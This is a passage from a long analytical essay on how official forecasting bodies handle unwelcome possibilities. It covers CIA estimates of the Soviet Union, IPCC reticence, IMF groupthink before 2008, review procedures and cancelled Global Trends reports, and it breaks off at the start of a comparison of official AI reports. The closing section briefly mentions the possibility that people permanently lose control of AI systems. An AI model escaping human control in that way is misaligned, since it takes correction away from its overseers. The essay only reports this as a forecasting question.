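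The reputational reason to copy a colleague depends on the assumption that able analysts tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the employer would put the chance that an analyst is able at 58 percent if the analyst was right and 38 percent if the analyst was wrong, whatever the colleague had said, and that reason would disappear. The assumption is reasonable for an intelligence agency, where the best analysts read the same cables, but weaker for a panel that mixes glaciologists with economists.

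The evidence on herding comes mostly from forecasts of company earnings. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) cites a study in which about 75 percent of financial analysts tended markedly to herd and about 10 percent tended to do the opposite. *Experts' earning forecasts* reports that the typical error was about ten times the spread between analysts' forecasts for large US companies, and about seven times for European companies. Herding would produce this pattern, but so would honest analysts who shared the same information and were surprised by the same events. Earnings forecasts also differ from official ones because anyone can check them within months. A forecaster looking 20 years ahead may retire before the outcome is known, so an employer can judge the forecast mainly by whether it agrees with those of colleagues.

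Concern for reputation can also push forecasters toward boldness. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this literature, describes a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which experts exaggerate. Able experts have better private information, which moves their views further from what everyone already believes, so experts who want to look able overstate how far their views have moved. Later in their careers, they become too cautious, because a large change of mind would suggest that they had been wrong before. An institution that publishes a forecast every year resembles these older experts.

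In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen compared forecasters competing in a contest with forecasters who want an audience to think them well informed. When only the most accurate forecaster wins, people spread their forecasts out too much, because a correct answer that everybody gave earns only a small share of the prize. When forecasters want to seem well informed and the audience assumes their forecasts are honest, they move their forecasts toward what the audience already expects. Once the audience allows for this, forecasters can no longer mislead it in this way, but their statements become vague. Official forecasting is much closer to the second setting, so one would expect official authors to be cautious and vague, and pundits and consultants competing for attention to exaggerate.

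### What MacEachin told the Senate

On the morning of 7 December 1988, Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, was briefing Bill Bradley, the only senator at a hearing in Washington. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was in New York to address the United Nations. MacEachin began by mentioning rumours of a large cut in the Soviet armed forces. During the briefing, word arrived that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops over two years, about a tenth of the total.

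The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript *Soviet Task Force* (1988) records MacEachin telling Bradley that nobody inside or outside government in 1984 had described, "even as a remote possibility", what had since happened in the Soviet Union. He said the United States spent a great deal on studying political instability around the world but had never really looked for forces that might begin a political transformation in Moscow. If somebody in the government had written such a forecast, he said, the CIA could not have published it. "People would have been calling for my head," he said, and he would not have published it himself.

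MacEachin gave a more recent example. If his office had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would offer to cut 500,000 troops, he said, people would have called the analysts crazy. They had already struggled to get "air space" for a possible cut of 50,000 to 60,000. When Bradley suggested that colleagues would have suppressed the larger prediction, MacEachin qualified his answer. If a reliable source close to the decision had reported it, the CIA would have passed the information on, but with many caveats and arguments based on how the Soviets were presumed to behave.

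MacEachin's testimony is better evidence of what an author would withhold than of the CIA suppressing a forecast, since he said that no such forecast existed. He knew the subject well, but he thought that publishing a correct forecast in 1984 would have endangered his job, and he would have kept quiet.

MacEachin had a motive to blame a hostile climate, because he was explaining a surprise to a senator who oversaw his agency, minutes after it happened. But he also admitted that he would have held the forecast back, which does not flatter him. Robert Blackwell, the senior intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, supported part of his account at the same hearing. Blackwell said that until that week the agencies had disagreed about whether Moscow would make any significant cut on its own, even one of 20,000.

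The CIA had studied how quickly Soviet forces in Europe could go to war, and one carelessly worded sentence suggested that they had become less ready in one respect. MacEachin told the hearing that the sentence "caused a furor in two continents". Officials from allied intelligence services kept taking him aside to ask when the CIA would give up its "silly position" that the Soviets could not go to war within 48 hours. Blackwell called the scrutiny of such texts "Talmudic".

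Yet MacEachin thought the pressure had improved his office's work. One critic attacked every military analysis the office sent him, and called the evidence Soviet disinformation when he could find nothing else wrong. MacEachin considered a draft pretty good if that was the critic's only objection. A high author's threshold can therefore improve the quality of what gets through, but it also keeps some material out.

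### What the CIA had written by then

In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up, critics accused the CIA of missing the Soviet decline altogether. MacEachin answered them in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* with excerpts from 36 documents. He was defending his own office and chose the excerpts himself, but they carry dates and most readers can check them against the originals.

Some of them don't fit well with what he had told Bradley. In September 1980 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, told a congressional committee that the Soviet economy might look so dismal by the mid-1980s that the leadership would unite behind more liberal policies, possibly including "structural reforms". Turner was publicly raising the possibility of roughly what Gorbachev began in 1985, but he was talking about economic policy and said little about the Communist Party losing control.

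The political warnings were weaker. In November 1985 the agencies' joint estimate on domestic stress in the Soviet Union did "not exclude the possibility" that tensions could seriously threaten the regime "at some unforeseeable future time". This is close to the vagueness that Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts. The sentence gives no probability, date or sign to watch for, so nothing that happened could prove it wrong, and it couldn't help a reader decide whether to prepare.

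An actual exclusion followed in April 1986. The agencies were finishing an estimate of the nuclear forces that Moscow would build over the next decade, and MacEachin's office calculated their cost. Spending on strategic weapons would have to grow by 11 percent a year under the lower projection, a rise of more than two thirds in five years, and by 13 percent a year under the higher one. The Soviets had sustained growth like that only once, at 10 percent a year from 1966 to 1970, when they started from a much lower base and their economy was growing more than twice as fast as analysts expected for the late 1980s. Unless Moscow cut its conventional forces deeply, the build-up would wreck the industrial modernisation at the centre of Gorbachev's programme.

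The office asked to record this as a dissent, but the published estimate left it out. MacEachin mentions that some officials thought Gorbachev's plan was a trick to gain breathing space, but he does not document why the dissent was dropped. The authors' own concern for credibility does not explain the omission well, because they wanted to publish the dissent and other people stopped them.

By June 1988 the office was able to publish the possibility. It concluded in a paper that there was "a good chance" Gorbachev would turn to unilateral defence cuts by the end of the decade, perhaps including troop cuts. He did so six months later. But the office did not say how large the cuts would be, and a few lines earlier it had forecast that defence spending would stay high and either remain flat or grow slowly. A reader who already doubted that Moscow would disarm could find support in the same summary.

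The agencies' joint view lagged behind. CIA's *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991* summarises an estimate on arms control in Europe that they issued on the eve of the UN speech. The agencies acknowledged that Moscow had strong economic and political reasons to negotiate over its conventional forces, but they expected it to prefer mutual reductions and thought an acceptable agreement might take years.

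A year later, in November 1989, most agencies expected Gorbachev to manage the turmoil without a harsh crackdown. John Helgerson, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, disagreed, and this time the estimate included the dissent. He saw a "significant chance" that Gorbachev would progressively lose control of events within two years, which is roughly what happened.

| Possibility | What analysts did with it | Verdict |
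|---|---|---|
| Political transformation led from Moscow, as of 1984 | MacEachin knew of no forecast, and would not have published one | Apparently never developed, so not an exclusion |
| An economy too weak for the projected nuclear build-up, April 1986 | CIA asked to dissent, and the estimate omitted it | Excluded, with no documented reason |
| Unilateral defence cuts by 1990, June 1988 | CIA published a "good chance" | Written, but not widely accepted |
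| Gorbachev losing control, November 1989 | The estimate printed CIA's dissent | Written, and some readers acted |

Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, later said that the pessimistic assessments had led the White House to set up a secret group under Condoleezza Rice, an adviser on Soviet affairs, to plan for a Soviet collapse. By his account, then, some officials did listen, although the quarrel of the 1990s can give the impression that nobody did. Planning took few resources, so a minority view in print was enough to prompt it.

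Many other readers missed what the CIA had written. In 1991 a panel of outside economists working for the House intelligence committee found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the agency's public reports could think the Soviet economy was booming. MacEachin blames poor communication between the CIA and policymakers, and concedes that the way the agency presented numbers contributed. A 1989 paper compared the Soviet economy with those of developing countries, but critics remembered its statement that the Soviet economy had once reached almost 60 percent of the size of America's.

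The CIA therefore did not simply fail, as the journalist's version of the story has it, but it did not predict everything either. MacEachin himself accepts that the agency did not forecast the breakup as inevitable, or say when and how it would happen. *The CIA Vindicated*, by Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson in The National Interest, goes further in the agency's defence and argues that it anticipated the collapse. It also observes that the CIA doubted Gorbachev's ability to keep control more than other agencies did, and that these doubts were stronger deeper inside the CIA. Managers may have softened forecasts on the way up because each layer had more to lose from a false alarm than the one below. But specialists may also have known more, or worried more about their own subject, and the pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

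### Erring on the side of least drama

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) proposed that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, although critics usually accuse them of alarmism. It argued that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one, and their forecasts err "on the side of least drama". On this view, scientists mind overstating a danger more than understating it, so b is larger than k in the author's threshold. A general fear of being wrong would make forecasts vague or conventional without pushing them in one direction. The climate modeller James Hansen had made a similar point, writing that the fear of "crying wolf" is more immediate than the fear of "fiddling while Rome burns".

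Brysse and colleagues rely mainly on other people's comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. A later review, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* (2009), found that Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking much faster than the models had simulated, and that rain in wet regions had become heavier faster than predicted. The IPCC's view on hurricanes was slightly more forceful than that of a panel of specialists.

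They also concede that scientists have sometimes over-predicted. Warming and sea-level rise were both lower than the central forecasts in the IPCC's first report, from 1990. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole like the one over Antarctica could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that destroys ozone, and their chemistry was sound. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the necessary clouds did not form, and no hole appeared.

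The reaction shows how harshly scientists can be criticized for a false alarm, even when they have said only that something could happen. The Washington Times accused NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole comparable to those in some Antarctic years did form in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no similar campaign against scientists for not being dramatic enough.

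Interviews provide the most direct evidence that authors hold back. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the ones in the IPCC's report. He attributed the difference to the danger of crying wolf too often. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He suggested that later authors had become cautious after the fossil fuel industry "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, who led the chapter in the 1995 report that attributed warming to human activity.

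Brysse and colleagues argue that politics cannot be the whole explanation, because scientists behave similarly when no industry is scrutinising their work. When geologists first proposed that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, many colleagues resisted the idea partly because it was so dramatic. One palaeontologist described their rule as a "principle of minimum astonishment".

One difficulty with the hypothesis is that dramatic claims are often less probable to begin with, so a careful reasoner would ask for more evidence before accepting them. Extra caution is a bias only if it exceeds what the low starting probability justifies. Scientists remember the dinosaur case because the astonishing idea won, so it doesn't show how many other astonishing ideas deserved to be rejected.

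The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they examine a small, though prominent, part of all climate projections. Their cases are also less independent than the number of reviews suggests. Rahmstorf led the comparison with the 2001 report and co-wrote *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, and the two use much of the same data. Fast-melting ice accounts for the underestimate of Arctic sea ice loss and for part of the underestimate of sea level rise. Brysse and colleagues also cited carbon emissions following the highest scenarios as a sign of underestimation, but emissions have since run well below the path in RCP8.5.

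Climate scientists raised similar objections to a 2019 newspaper article with a similar thesis. According to Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, they thought the article cited predictions that had been too low and left out those that were accurate or too high. Warming since the 1980s had roughly matched projections, and the 1990 IPCC report had projected slightly too much. The reviewers agreed that polar ice had melted faster than early forecasts suggested, but thought this was because scientists knew little about ice at the time. Lauren Simkins, a geologist, wrote that the IPCC had not deliberately lowered its projections and that researchers were still discovering important processes.

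Missing knowledge and reticence would both produce forecasts that are too low, so counting how often forecasts were too low cannot tell them apart. A better test would be to ask authors privately for their own probabilities before they write a report, then compare those with the published ones. If Shanklin is right, authors will privately give severe outcomes higher probabilities than they publish. For now, the reticence hypothesis has reasonable support for ice and hardly any for temperature, where scientists had good models and the forecasts came out about right. That would make sense if reticence does most harm when no model can supply the number and authors have to vouch for it themselves.

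### Do audiences punish uncertain advice?

Authors may also overestimate b. Psychologists have found that people judge advisers who admit uncertainty more favorably than most forecasters would guess.

Forecasters have some reason to fear that giving moderate probabilities will make them seem less knowledgeable. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who gave probabilities that various shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think that he knew more, even though he was overconfident.

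In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated sounding unsure of oneself from confidently stating that an outcome is uncertain, two things that earlier research had mixed together. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people rated advisers lower for sounding unsure, but not for giving a range, a probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

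Trust in institutions also seems fairly robust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure was presented as uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

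Using numbers also helps forecasters keep their credibility when an unlikely event happens. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark (2019) had people read a forecast that a geological event was unlikely and then learn that it had happened. The forecaster's credibility suffered least if the forecast had been numerical. Most readers take "unlikely" to mean that the event will not happen, but they take "20 percent" to mean that it might.

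Kent worried most that readers would tire of false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested this effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if untreated roads froze. Making the advice slightly less prone to false alarms had no significant effect on how often people followed it or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both.

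These participants were mostly judging strangers on matters that were of little consequence to them. Nobody in the experiments had a reason to discredit the adviser, as NASA's critics did in 1992, and none of the forecasts would have upset a government's plans. The studies also tested ordinary events much more than outlandish ones, so they provide little evidence of how a minister would receive a 5 percent chance of upheaval. They support the narrower conclusion that the public does not dislike probabilities as such, and that forecasters who avoid numbers to protect their reputations probably make themselves more vulnerable.

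Stating a probability could greatly change what gets written. The author with b and k both at 2g stays silent when the probability is below 40 percent. If stating a probability cuts the embarrassment of a non-event to 0.1g, that threshold falls to 0.1/3.1, or about 3 percent, close to that of the reader who would prepare at 2 percent. MacEachin had such estimates with him on the day he told Bradley what he could not have published. They came from a small group of academics who had recently considered Gorbachev's future for MacEachin's office, and he passed them on "for what it is worth." The academics gave a 25 percent chance that Gorbachev would consolidate his power, a 45 percent chance that he would have to compromise, and a 30 percent chance that he would be out of office within a few years.

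## Coordinating, reviewing and approving the text

In April 1986 the CIA's Soviet analysts wanted to tell readers that Moscow could not afford the nuclear forces the intelligence agencies expected it to build, but the published estimate left this out. In most institutions, forecasters do not have the final say over their text. Other agencies, governments or managers review it before release, under rules that determine who can remove or restore a sentence.

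### Three ways to clear a forecast

Coordinating a US intelligence estimate among the agencies "can be quite lengthy", according to the Congressional Research Service. For the 2007 estimate on terrorist threats to the United States, the National Intelligence Council began holding round tables on the terms of reference in October 2006. It circulated a draft in May 2007 and then held several days of coordination meetings, according to an official account that OODA Loop reprinted. Officers from the CIA's clandestine service and the FBI checked how the draft used their sources, and outside experts read it.

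When the agency heads consider the final text, they cannot overrule the Director of National Intelligence. In Sherman Kent's time, when the head of the CIA had this role, the other intelligence chiefs could argue with him but could not outvote him. The director does not always use this power. The 1962 estimate on Cuba was formally McCone's own, yet it contradicted his view. The other chiefs could also dissent, and according to a CIA description of the process, any agency may dissent from any part of an estimate. Analysts can therefore get an omitted possibility published as a dissent if their agency will argue for it, but not if their own superiors disagree with them. Kent (1975) also lists post-mortems on gaps in the intelligence and studies of whether estimates had proved valid.

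Policymakers do not help coordinate the text, which protects the analysts from pressure. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts also had to stay out of policy. When officials asked how other countries would react to an American move, they had to specify the move, and analysts could not add others. So an estimate could leave out an important possibility because nobody in the government had proposed the action that would cause it.

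Governments have a much larger role at the IPCC. They agree on the outline of a report, and scientists write the chapters and revise them after rounds of outside comment. Governments also comment on the draft summary for policymakers, and their delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, to go through it line by line. They send difficult passages to smaller groups and try to reach consensus, so one determined government can often get a sentence removed or weakened. The authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot force governments to keep a sentence. The delegates then accept the full report without editing its chapters line by line.

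Material that governments remove from an IPCC summary usually still appears elsewhere. In Berlin in April 2014, governments deleted charts of emissions by country income group from the summary on reducing emissions, but the charts stayed in the longer technical summary. The IPCC also publishes drafts and reviewers' comments, so outsiders can compare versions.

The IMF clears its forecasts almost entirely in-house. For a regular report on a member country, a team of economists writes a briefing paper, visits the country and drafts the report. Other departments comment, a reviewing department signs off, and management clears the text for the Executive Board, which represents the member governments. The IMF's two main global publications, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, also go to other departments for comment and to the Board for discussion. Board members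 can object to a report, but staff economists have no right to publish a dissent.

| Text | Who can remove a sentence | Who can restore it | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate | The director, or the agencies by agreement | The director, or any agency in the form of a dissent | Printed dissents, and drafts that usually stay classified |
| IPCC summary | In practice, any government that keeps objecting | The delegates by consensus, if the authors confirm that the chapters support it | The full chapters, drafts and review comments |
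| IMF report | Drafters and managers, sometimes after a government complains | IMF management | Internal comments and Board papers, which can stay closed for 5 to 20 years |

### The IMF before the financial crisis

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes in unusual detail how a warning can get lost during internal clearance. The office, which is independent of IMF management, studied mainly the years 2004 to 2007. Its evaluators read public and confidential documents, surveyed staff, and interviewed managers, Board members and officials from member countries. They compared these accounts and discarded unusual views unless they found other support for them. This makes the quotations more representative, but the rule is awkward in a study of how an institution ignores minority opinions.

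The evaluators asked whether the IMF had identified the weaknesses that made a crisis possible. They did not fault it for failing to predict the crisis itself, and they acknowledged using hindsight. Even without hindsight, the documents from the time reflect badly on the IMF. In April 2006 its two main publications played down the growing share of unconventional American mortgages, arguing that a slower housing market would probably have little effect on banks. In April 2007, when American subprime lenders were already failing, the IMF forecast that "world growth will continue to be strong" and judged that the risks had fallen since the previous September.

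Some people inside the IMF had seen the danger. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a Federal Reserve conference that new financial products could leave countries more exposed to turmoil than before. He said that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks, and that people should prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn". The IMF put the speech on its website but never took up the argument in its main publications. Evaluators were most often told that colleagues had considered the event improbable, as Rajan himself had. He was addressing readers who would prepare even for an unlikely event, but his colleagues dismissed his argument as though he had made a prediction.

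Reviewers also had doubts. In the autumn of 2005 one department warned that the most damaging bubbles last long enough for almost every institution to believe in a "new paradigm". Management, many Board members and most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 *Global Financial Stability Report* doubted its conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient, but the conclusion stayed in. Departments typically commented after the drafters had made up their minds, and the drafters made only minimal changes in response.

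These doubts complicate the evaluators' best-known finding, that the IMF suffered from a high degree of groupthink. They define groupthink as a cohesive group's tendency to consider questions only within one way of thinking, without challenging its basic premises. IMF staff were mostly macroeconomists who expected market discipline to keep banks safe and thought a major crisis in a rich country unlikely. Their main model represented money and asset markets only crudely. The confidential Board sessions were about as optimistic as the published reports, so the staff as a whole were not hiding a more pessimistic forecast from the public. But the staff were not unanimous, since most reviewers doubted a central claim. More likely, many people had separate doubts and nobody had the job of putting them together.

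IMF departments worked in silos, without sharing information or seeking advice from one another. In a survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments responsible for individual countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*, mostly because it told them little about their own countries. In August 2008 the IMF issued two reports on Iceland, whose banks had grown from about the size of its annual GDP in 2003 to nearly ten times its GDP within a few years. One report cited stress tests suggesting that the banking system was resilient, while the other warned that the economy could face severe financial strain. A crisis began within months. Somebody with authority over both reports could have noticed the contradiction without foreseeing the crisis.

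Staff also censored themselves. Several senior staff members felt that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and another person told the evaluators that in dealing with the largest shareholders "you're owned by these governments". One economist who had worked on a large country described the final meetings with its officials as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Yet staff and managers reported no overt pressure over the reports on the United States. The evaluators concluded that political constraints were not a major cause of the failure, except possibly for self-censorship. Interviews after a failure are weak evidence of motive, because people are more comfortable saying they feared their superiors than admitting they were wrong.

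The omission of rich countries from the IMF's Vulnerability Exercise is better documented. The IMF started the exercise in 2001 to find emerging economies at risk of a crisis, and it worked well. Using data from September 2007, the IMF rated every emerging economy that later asked for one of its programmes as having medium or high vulnerability. As early as 2003, some senior staff and Board members suggested including rich countries, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments. When the IMF tested the rich-country version on data from 2006, the results pointed to a high risk of crisis in the United States, Britain and Iceland. The designers already knew what had happened, so the test does not prove that an earlier version would have worked. But the exercise could not identify risks in the countries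 with the largest financial systems while it left them out.

### What the IMF changed

The IMF's managing director and Board broadly agreed with the report. By then the IMF had started an Early Warning Exercise and studies of how trouble spreads from large economies, and had made financial stability assessments mandatory for the 25 most important financial sectors. The United States had refused such an assessment from 2004 to 2007. An assessment might not have helped much, since a similar review of Britain in 2006 had been reassuring.

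In their formal reply, IMF staff wrote that the larger challenge was to ensure that the new work led to frank discussion of vulnerabilities, "at least in private" when public discussion was impossible (IMF, 2011). A private warning may help the government that receives it, but banks and neighbouring countries can't act on it if they don't hear it. The evaluators had wanted more openness, and suggested that the IMF consider issuing staff reports without the Board's endorsement, record minority views better in the summaries of Board discussions, and set up a unit to study unlikely disasters. They also pointed out that the IMF had called for similar reforms after earlier crises but had not carried out all of them.

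A second evaluation that year covered the IMF's research. Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) reports that academics and national officials thought the research reached predetermined conclusions. A majority of the staff who answered the evaluators' survey said their conclusions had to align with the IMF's views. The evaluation supports the earlier findings but came too soon to show whether the reforms had worked.

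Later reviews by the same office show that the IMF's methods improved more than its habits. In 2016 the office found that IMF staff had shared a belief before the euro crisis that Europe was different. It also could not locate written records on some sensitive matters from the rescues that followed. Most of those events came before the reforms could have had much effect. In 2019 the office concluded that the IMF had substantially improved its monitoring of financial systems, although the quality was still uneven. Neither review can show how staff would treat a future warning that contradicts the house view.

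### Global Trends

The Global Trends reports went through less negotiation than a formal estimate. The National Intelligence Council presented the 2021 edition as its own perspective, not as the official, coordinated view of the US intelligence agencies. This gave the writers more freedom to speculate, but it also left other agencies with no formal right to restore a rejected possibility.

The Council published *Global Trends 2025* in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The report discussed the financial crisis, but its main theme was still a gradual shift of wealth and economic power from West to East. The Council did not expect the international system to break down completely. *Global Trends 2025* also included fictional scenarios with sudden shocks, such as a hurricane that devastates New York.

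Before writing its 2012 edition, the Council commissioned an outside review of the first four. The reviewers thought the series had usually got the direction of change right but tended to underestimate its speed. They wanted more discussion of crises and discontinuities, and felt that even the word "trends" suggested continuity. They credited the 2008 edition with paying more attention to shocks than earlier ones. Wirtz and George (2022), in *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, found several analytical biases in that edition. They argue that intelligence officers and scholars have spent little time studying why such forecasts miss some important developments altogether.

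The National Intelligence Council seems to have taken some of this advice. Its *Global Trends Home Page* (2017) summarises the launch of the next edition, where speakers emphasised resilience as a way of managing "surprise and discontinuity". This is reasonable when forecasters cannot say which shock is coming, but a planner cannot do much with general advice to be resilient.

When Tulsi Gabbard stopped the 2025 edition, her office accused its writers of neglecting their group's purpose, breaking professional standards and pushing a political agenda. ODNI's announcement did not identify the standards or quote the draft. Outsiders can assess only the complaint that the agenda ran counter to "all of the current President's national security priorities", which is a poor test of a forecast that looks 20 years ahead. A draft might conflict with a president's priorities because its authors were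 partisan, or because they expected a problem that the president considered unimportant.

Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, called the accusations nonsensical. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, he argues that few intelligence products are further removed from current policy debates, because the series looks so far ahead and identifies problems without recommending solutions. But he bases this argument on the earlier editions, which do not show what was in this one. If the draft argued for particular policies, it broke the Council's rule against doing so.

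Former officials blamed the draft's treatment of climate change, the only part of its contents that has become public. Their account fits a decision about another report that spring. The agencies' annual threat assessment left out climate change, and Senator Angus King asked Gabbard who had decided to drop it after it had appeared in all 11 previous reports, according to Asia Times (2025). She replied that the assessment focused on the most extreme and direct threats. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) reports that she also denied telling the agencies to avoid the subject. The two omissions make the officials' account more plausible, but they do not establish what the draft said about climate change or whether it covered the subject well.

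Reviving the series would be slow. Straight Arrow News points out that staff have traditionally spent months preparing each edition under one administration for release early in the next.

Gabbard had already tightened control over the Council's other work. In spring 2025 the Council judged that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting a claim President Trump had used to justify deportations. Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. She later fired the Council's two acting leaders. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that everything the Council produced then needed approval from Gabbard or one of her deputies, and that one official called the flow of reports a trickle. Her office said such reviews were normal and the extra scrutiny would keep political priorities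 out of the work. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kent's request, because he was concerned with the document's political consequences.

Gabbard resigned in May 2026. According to Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*, several of the Council's senior staff reportedly left the following month, along with the deputy who oversaw the Council. But the Council had kept writing unwelcome judgments. One report, which became public only through a leak when The Washington Post revealed it in March, concluded that even a large American attack was unlikely to bring down Iran's government.

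Institutions can also withdraw a report years after publishing it. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered staff to retract or substantially revise 19 finished reports that he considered politically biased or poorly argued. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026), a strong critic of the administration, defends one from 2021 on women who recruit for violent white supremacist groups, arguing that later cases have borne it out. The CIA released that report and two others with redactions, so anyone can check Ratcliffe's criticism against most of the text. People outside the government cannot check the cancelled edition of Global Trends in this way.

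### What reviewers catch

Review also removes much that should be removed. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that the country wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed this in the text. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that the Air Force's intelligence director disputed another claim, that Iraq was probably developing drones to deliver biological agents. After the invasion, investigators found that both dissenters had been closer to the truth than the majority. Coordination had identified the errors, but they stayed in the estimate. The agencies later required the clandestine service to review sources, and tried to make disagreements easier to see.

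The IPCC's 2007 warning about faster ice flow became stronger between the draft summary and the version that governments approved. Reviewers of another IPCC volume from that year questioned its claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The authors kept the date, and in 2010 the IPCC admitted that it was poorly substantiated. Authors who ignore reviewers can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it.

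Responsible Statecraft argues that coordination is a sound way to remove basic errors but a poor way to anticipate discontinuities. Its examples are mostly consensus judgments that proved wrong, so they do not reveal how often the consensus was right. But there is a simple reason to expect the pattern. Suppose that 100 delegations read a draft, and each has a 3 percent chance of noticing a certain mistake. The probability that at least one notices it is

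1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

Now suppose that another sentence is correct but unwelcome, and that each delegation has a 1 percent chance of blocking it. The sentence survives with a probability of only

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

Real delegations do not act independently, and they usually bargain over a sentence before deleting it. The example still shows that letting many people comment brings most of the benefit, while letting each of them block a sentence causes most of the loss. The rules for US estimates largely separate these powers, since an agency that loses the argument can dissent but cannot veto. The IMF had the opposite problem in 2006, when drafters could ignore objections from most of their reviewers. Requiring drafters to answer each serious objection in writing would have made objections harder to ignore without giving anybody a veto.

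### Signs that a possibility was negotiated away

Readers who cannot see the drafts can look in the published text for signs that material was removed. Each sign below could have an innocent explanation, so finding one is a reason to ask what happened but doesn't prove that anyone suppressed anything.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A heading or note excludes something that could change the main figure | Rapid ice flow in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table | Nobody had a usable model |
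| A danger appears without a size or probability, beneath a reassuring headline | Financial risks in the IMF's reports before the crisis | The authors thought it minor |
| "Cannot exclude", with no date or probability | The 1985 estimate on Soviet domestic stress | The authors knew nothing more precise |
| The full report contains results that the summary lacks | The IPCC's 2014 charts of emissions by income group | The summary was short of space |
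| Two reports from one institution disagree about the same risk | The IMF on Iceland in August 2008 | The teams were answering different questions |
| A comparison leaves out an obvious group | Rich countries in the IMF's Vulnerability Exercise | The method suited only emerging economies |
| A regular subject disappears without explanation | Climate change in the 2025 US threat assessment | More urgent threats took its place |

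The last of these is the easiest to check, because a reader only needs the previous editions. It is stronger evidence if the text still covers the subject's effects. The 2025 threat assessment did not discuss climate change as a threat, but it did cover the security consequences of melting Arctic sea ice. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) reports that the 2026 assessment left out foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade, although it was a midterm election year. Seven months earlier, Gabbard had announced that she was scaling back the centre that tracked foreign influence on elections, which she considered redundant and accused of helping to censor political opponents. Somebody may have cut the subject during review, or there may have been fewer people left to propose it.

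## What official AI reports include and leave out

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described intelligent machines designing still more intelligent ones until people could no longer control them. The White House set this possibility aside because it agreed with private-sector experts that AI able to match people at every kind of thinking was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about such AI "should have little impact on current policy". Only one decade has passed, so nobody can call the forecast wrong yet, but governments have stopped following the advice. They have held a series of summits on advanced AI since 2023, and the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, led to a regular international report on the technology's dangers.

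In Global Trends 2040, published in 2021, the National Intelligence Council briefly listed "runaway AI" among the threats to human existence, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and described such events as improbable and hard to forecast. ChatGPT came out the following year, but the Council never published an update because the director of national intelligence cancelled the series.

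Anyone writing an official AI report in 2026 had to decide how to handle three possibilities, each of which would overturn most other forecasts. AI systems might take over much of AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. People might permanently lose control of AI systems. Economic growth might rise far above its trend.

### Six documents compared

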